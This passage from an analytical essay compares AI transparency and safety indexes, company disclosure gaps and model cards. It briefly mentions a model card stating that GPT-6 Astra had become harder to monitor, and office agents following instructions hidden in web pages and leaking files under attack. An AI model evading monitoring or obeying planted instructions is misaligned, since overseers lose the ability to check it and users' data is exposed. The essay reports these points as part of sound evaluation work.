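The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025, which appears to be the latest edition. Much of the fall came from changes in the index rather than from companies becoming less open.

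The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. A fairer comparison uses companies scored in both years. Wan and colleagues give both scores for eight of them:

2024 average: (56 + 64 + 41 + 51 + 47 + 49 + 60 + 55) ÷ 8 ≈ 53

2025 average: (72 + 95 + 39 + 46 + 41 + 35 + 31 + 18) ÷ 8 ≈ 47

These are the scores of Writer, IBM, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, in that order. Their average fell by about 6 points, roughly a third of the headline fall of 17 points. The changes varied widely between companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

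Harder questions may explain part of the remaining fall. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for after pretraining.

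The way the team gathered information also affects the scores. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, compared with 25 for those that did not. A company can put unpublished facts in its own report, whereas the index team can use only what it finds. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so their scores might have fallen even if their disclosure habits had stayed the same. The same effect probably inflated the rise in 2024, when companies first wrote reports and released new information on about 17 questions each.

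Individual answers provide better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs reported using 1.2 trillion training tokens, then stopped disclosing the amount. Changes in scoring cannot explain why these companies withheld information they had previously disclosed. The index therefore supports the claim that some companies became less open, but not the claim that the industry became less open by 17 points.

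### What companies left out, and why

Companies disclosed least about their data, earning 15% of the points for its size, languages, subjects and availability. They earned 25% for information on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental effects.

Two other gaps matter more to anyone assessing a safety claim. No company reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers could not tell whether a model had solved a problem or remembered it. GPT-6 Sol scored lower on newly disclosed software flaws, which suggests how much remembering can raise a score. No company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of safeguards.

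Companies disclosed more about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do, while four published risk results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good ability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue its developer.

Anthropic answered 27 questions the same way, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons for withholding information. It said that details of its training data could help people plant false material in that data, and that the industry had no standard way to report environmental effects. It also argued that a training compute figure that looks harmless alone could reveal trade secrets when combined with other figures.

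That last argument is partly persuasive, because a competitor who knows any two of training compute, active parameters and training tokens can calculate the third. This is a reason to withhold two of those figures or to give ranges, but it does not explain why Google left out a description of the architecture. Google also warned that combined figures could create security risks, but did not show how an attacker would use them.

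Anthropic and Google both explained how they protect their model weights from theft, although secrecy might seem easier to defend on this subject than on others. Wan and colleagues think a company can provide the level of detail the index requires with little or no loss of security.

Some information may now reach governments but not the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which tracks 13 organisations, warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour confidential disclosure. A company's score in an index based on public documents could therefore fall even if the company gives regulators more information every year.

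### Rankings that disagree

The Future of Life Institute index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. None of the indicators covers architecture. Under technical specifications, reviewers check whether a company publishes its system prompts and the rules it wants its model to follow, and only Anthropic published both.

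The table sets its grades beside scores from the Transparency Index.

| Company | Transparency Index 2024 | Transparency Index 2025 | Safety Index 2026, information sharing | Safety Index 2026, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Not graded | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | B+ | C+ |
| Google | 47 | 41 | B− | C |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | B− | C |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | D− | F |
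| Meta | 60 | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | D | D− |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | D | F |

The two indexes have the same leaders among the companies they both cover, but they differ on DeepSeek. DeepSeek came within three points of OpenAI in 2025, mainly because it disclosed much more about its model and computing power. A year later it failed the Safety Index, which gave it no credit for those disclosures.

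The Safety Index measures cooperation with its publisher as well as safety. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine companies did. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with that policy, which has little to do with the quality of its documents. Reviewers set their own weights, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much these indicators affected a grade.

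The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume that their official documents are truthful. It also often can't tell whether a company has weak safety practices or just hasn't described them.

A third ranking, by Mamirov and colleagues, gave xAI about 80%, level with Anthropic, whereas the Transparency Index gave xAI 14 out of 100. Their automated system searches for public documents and has three language models vote on how complete they are.

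The two systems scored different models and used different questions. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, attacks and dangerous uses, and the automated system gives 45% of its marks for safety evaluation and critical risks. The Transparency Index gives 34% of its points for data, computing power and other resources, on which xAI published almost nothing. A ranking is therefore hard to interpret without its list of questions. Differences in accuracy may also have contributed to the different results, since the automated system scored 50 models for less than $3, while the Transparency Index took its team a year.

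### Late, missing and shrinking documents

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the early version as experimental, and published the model's first model card about three weeks later. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3 in July 2026 before publishing the details of its architecture.

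The explanations from OpenAI and Google depend on words that companies can define themselves. Google also told the index team that it may release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to trusted testers, then to a small share of users. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it leaves no obvious release day. For outside users, the card is late if it appears after they get access, whatever the company calls that stage. California's law now leaves less room for such choices because it defines the models it covers by training compute.

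The leading companies' documents have not shrunk overall. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The longest from OpenAI was the GPT-6 Astra card, at about 28,000 words according to the companion website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*.

Some topics now get less coverage, however. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the company warned, suspended and banned people who repeatedly broke its rules. Its card for o3 included little on this subject beyond a statement that the model could refuse to use the image tool for a forbidden request. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of behaviour the company restricted, but Meta published neither a technical report nor a similar list for Llama 4.

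A reader should check whether information has moved before concluding that a company has withdrawn it. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) looked for evidence about the ethical sourcing of 26 models that write code, including consent for data use, licences, working conditions and energy use. Each topic was scored from 0 to 5. The average score was 1.77 using only the model cards, and 2.82 when the researchers also followed the cards' references to papers, repositories and other documents.

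Including the linked documents reversed the apparent trend. Among large changes from one release to the next, the model cards alone showed 14 declines and 7 improvements, while the cards and linked documents together showed 7 declines and 16 improvements. Linked documents can contain information that the cards omit. For example, the standard field for carbon emissions was blank in all 26 cards, but some of the technical papers contained the figures.

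Scattering disclosures across documents is a fault even if nothing is missing. Xu and colleagues found that some linked documents described a different model or version from the one that cited them. A customer could follow such a link and rely on a result for the wrong product. Even experts miss some of this information. When the Transparency Index team also searched with an AI agent, the agent found extra information on an average of 13 questions per company and missed information that people had found on 8.

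### Why length is a poor guide

Reading the 22 cards that Campsie and colleagues collected would take about 32 hours at 250 words a minute, and the reader would still struggle to compare the models. Some cards concentrate on abilities and others on safety, and the number of measured results ranges from a few to dozens.

A card's length depends partly on how much the company tested and partly on how it writes. A long card may include logs, exact settings and failed tests that experts need. It may also repeat the same assurance in several chapters, or bury a bad result on page 150. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra has only seven points, but in the fifth the company states plainly that the model had become harder to monitor. For most customers, that point is more useful than several chapters of high scores.

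A short summary can also distort. Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful facts about each model onto a trading card. Free Systems' card for Astra puts an overall capability score of 99 at the top, followed by the model's success in advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games. Someone choosing an office agent would learn that Astra is clever, but would need to look further to find out how often it follows instructions hidden in a web page.

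How quickly a reader can find the answer to a specific question is a better measure of a disclosure than its length. The office agent's customers want to know how many attacks the developer tried, how many leaked a file and which safeguards were on. A developer can answer all three questions in one paragraph, and adding 200 pages doesn't help if an answer is still missing.

### Whether scores reward paperwork

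The office agent's developer could earn a point in the Transparency Index for testing the agent against 300 attacks and publishing the results, whether 3 attacks succeeded or 200 did. It could earn another for publishing how much water it used in training. An unsafe product with complete documentation could therefore outscore a safe one whose developer published little.

Giving equal points for good and bad results has the advantage that a company loses no points by being honest about a failure. Wan and colleagues present the total as a measure of transparency, but a company can still advertise a high score, and buyers may mistake it for a safety rating.

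A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the index. Companies gained points by answering emails and joining calls during the response period. Nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of examples the index team supplied. The answers can still be true, and they include scores for individual risks such as deception and violence. But a small company with equally good practices and no one to fill in the forms would score lower.

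Yes-or-no points can also hide a change in usefulness. In 2024, Meta reported that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which earned a point. In 2025, it reported 7.38 million hours on H100 chips for its Llama 4 models, without the number of chips, and lost the point. The newer figure lets outsiders estimate the training compute. If each chip completed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be:

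7.38 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The number of chips alone does not allow this calculation, because it leaves out how long they ran.

The strongest evidence that companies favour easy disclosures is their choice of what to disclose. All 13 published terms of use, a change log and a list of forbidden uses, which lawyers and customers would demand anyway. No company reported how much its tests overlapped with its training data, a figure that could have made its best scores look worse.

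Even so, scoring has led companies to disclose facts they might otherwise have withheld. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect model weights, despite promising the US government that they would protect them. By the end of the 2025 index, 8 of 13 had described their protections, some for the first time in response to the index's questions. Readers can use those answers, and the list of questions each company left blank, even if they ignore the total score.
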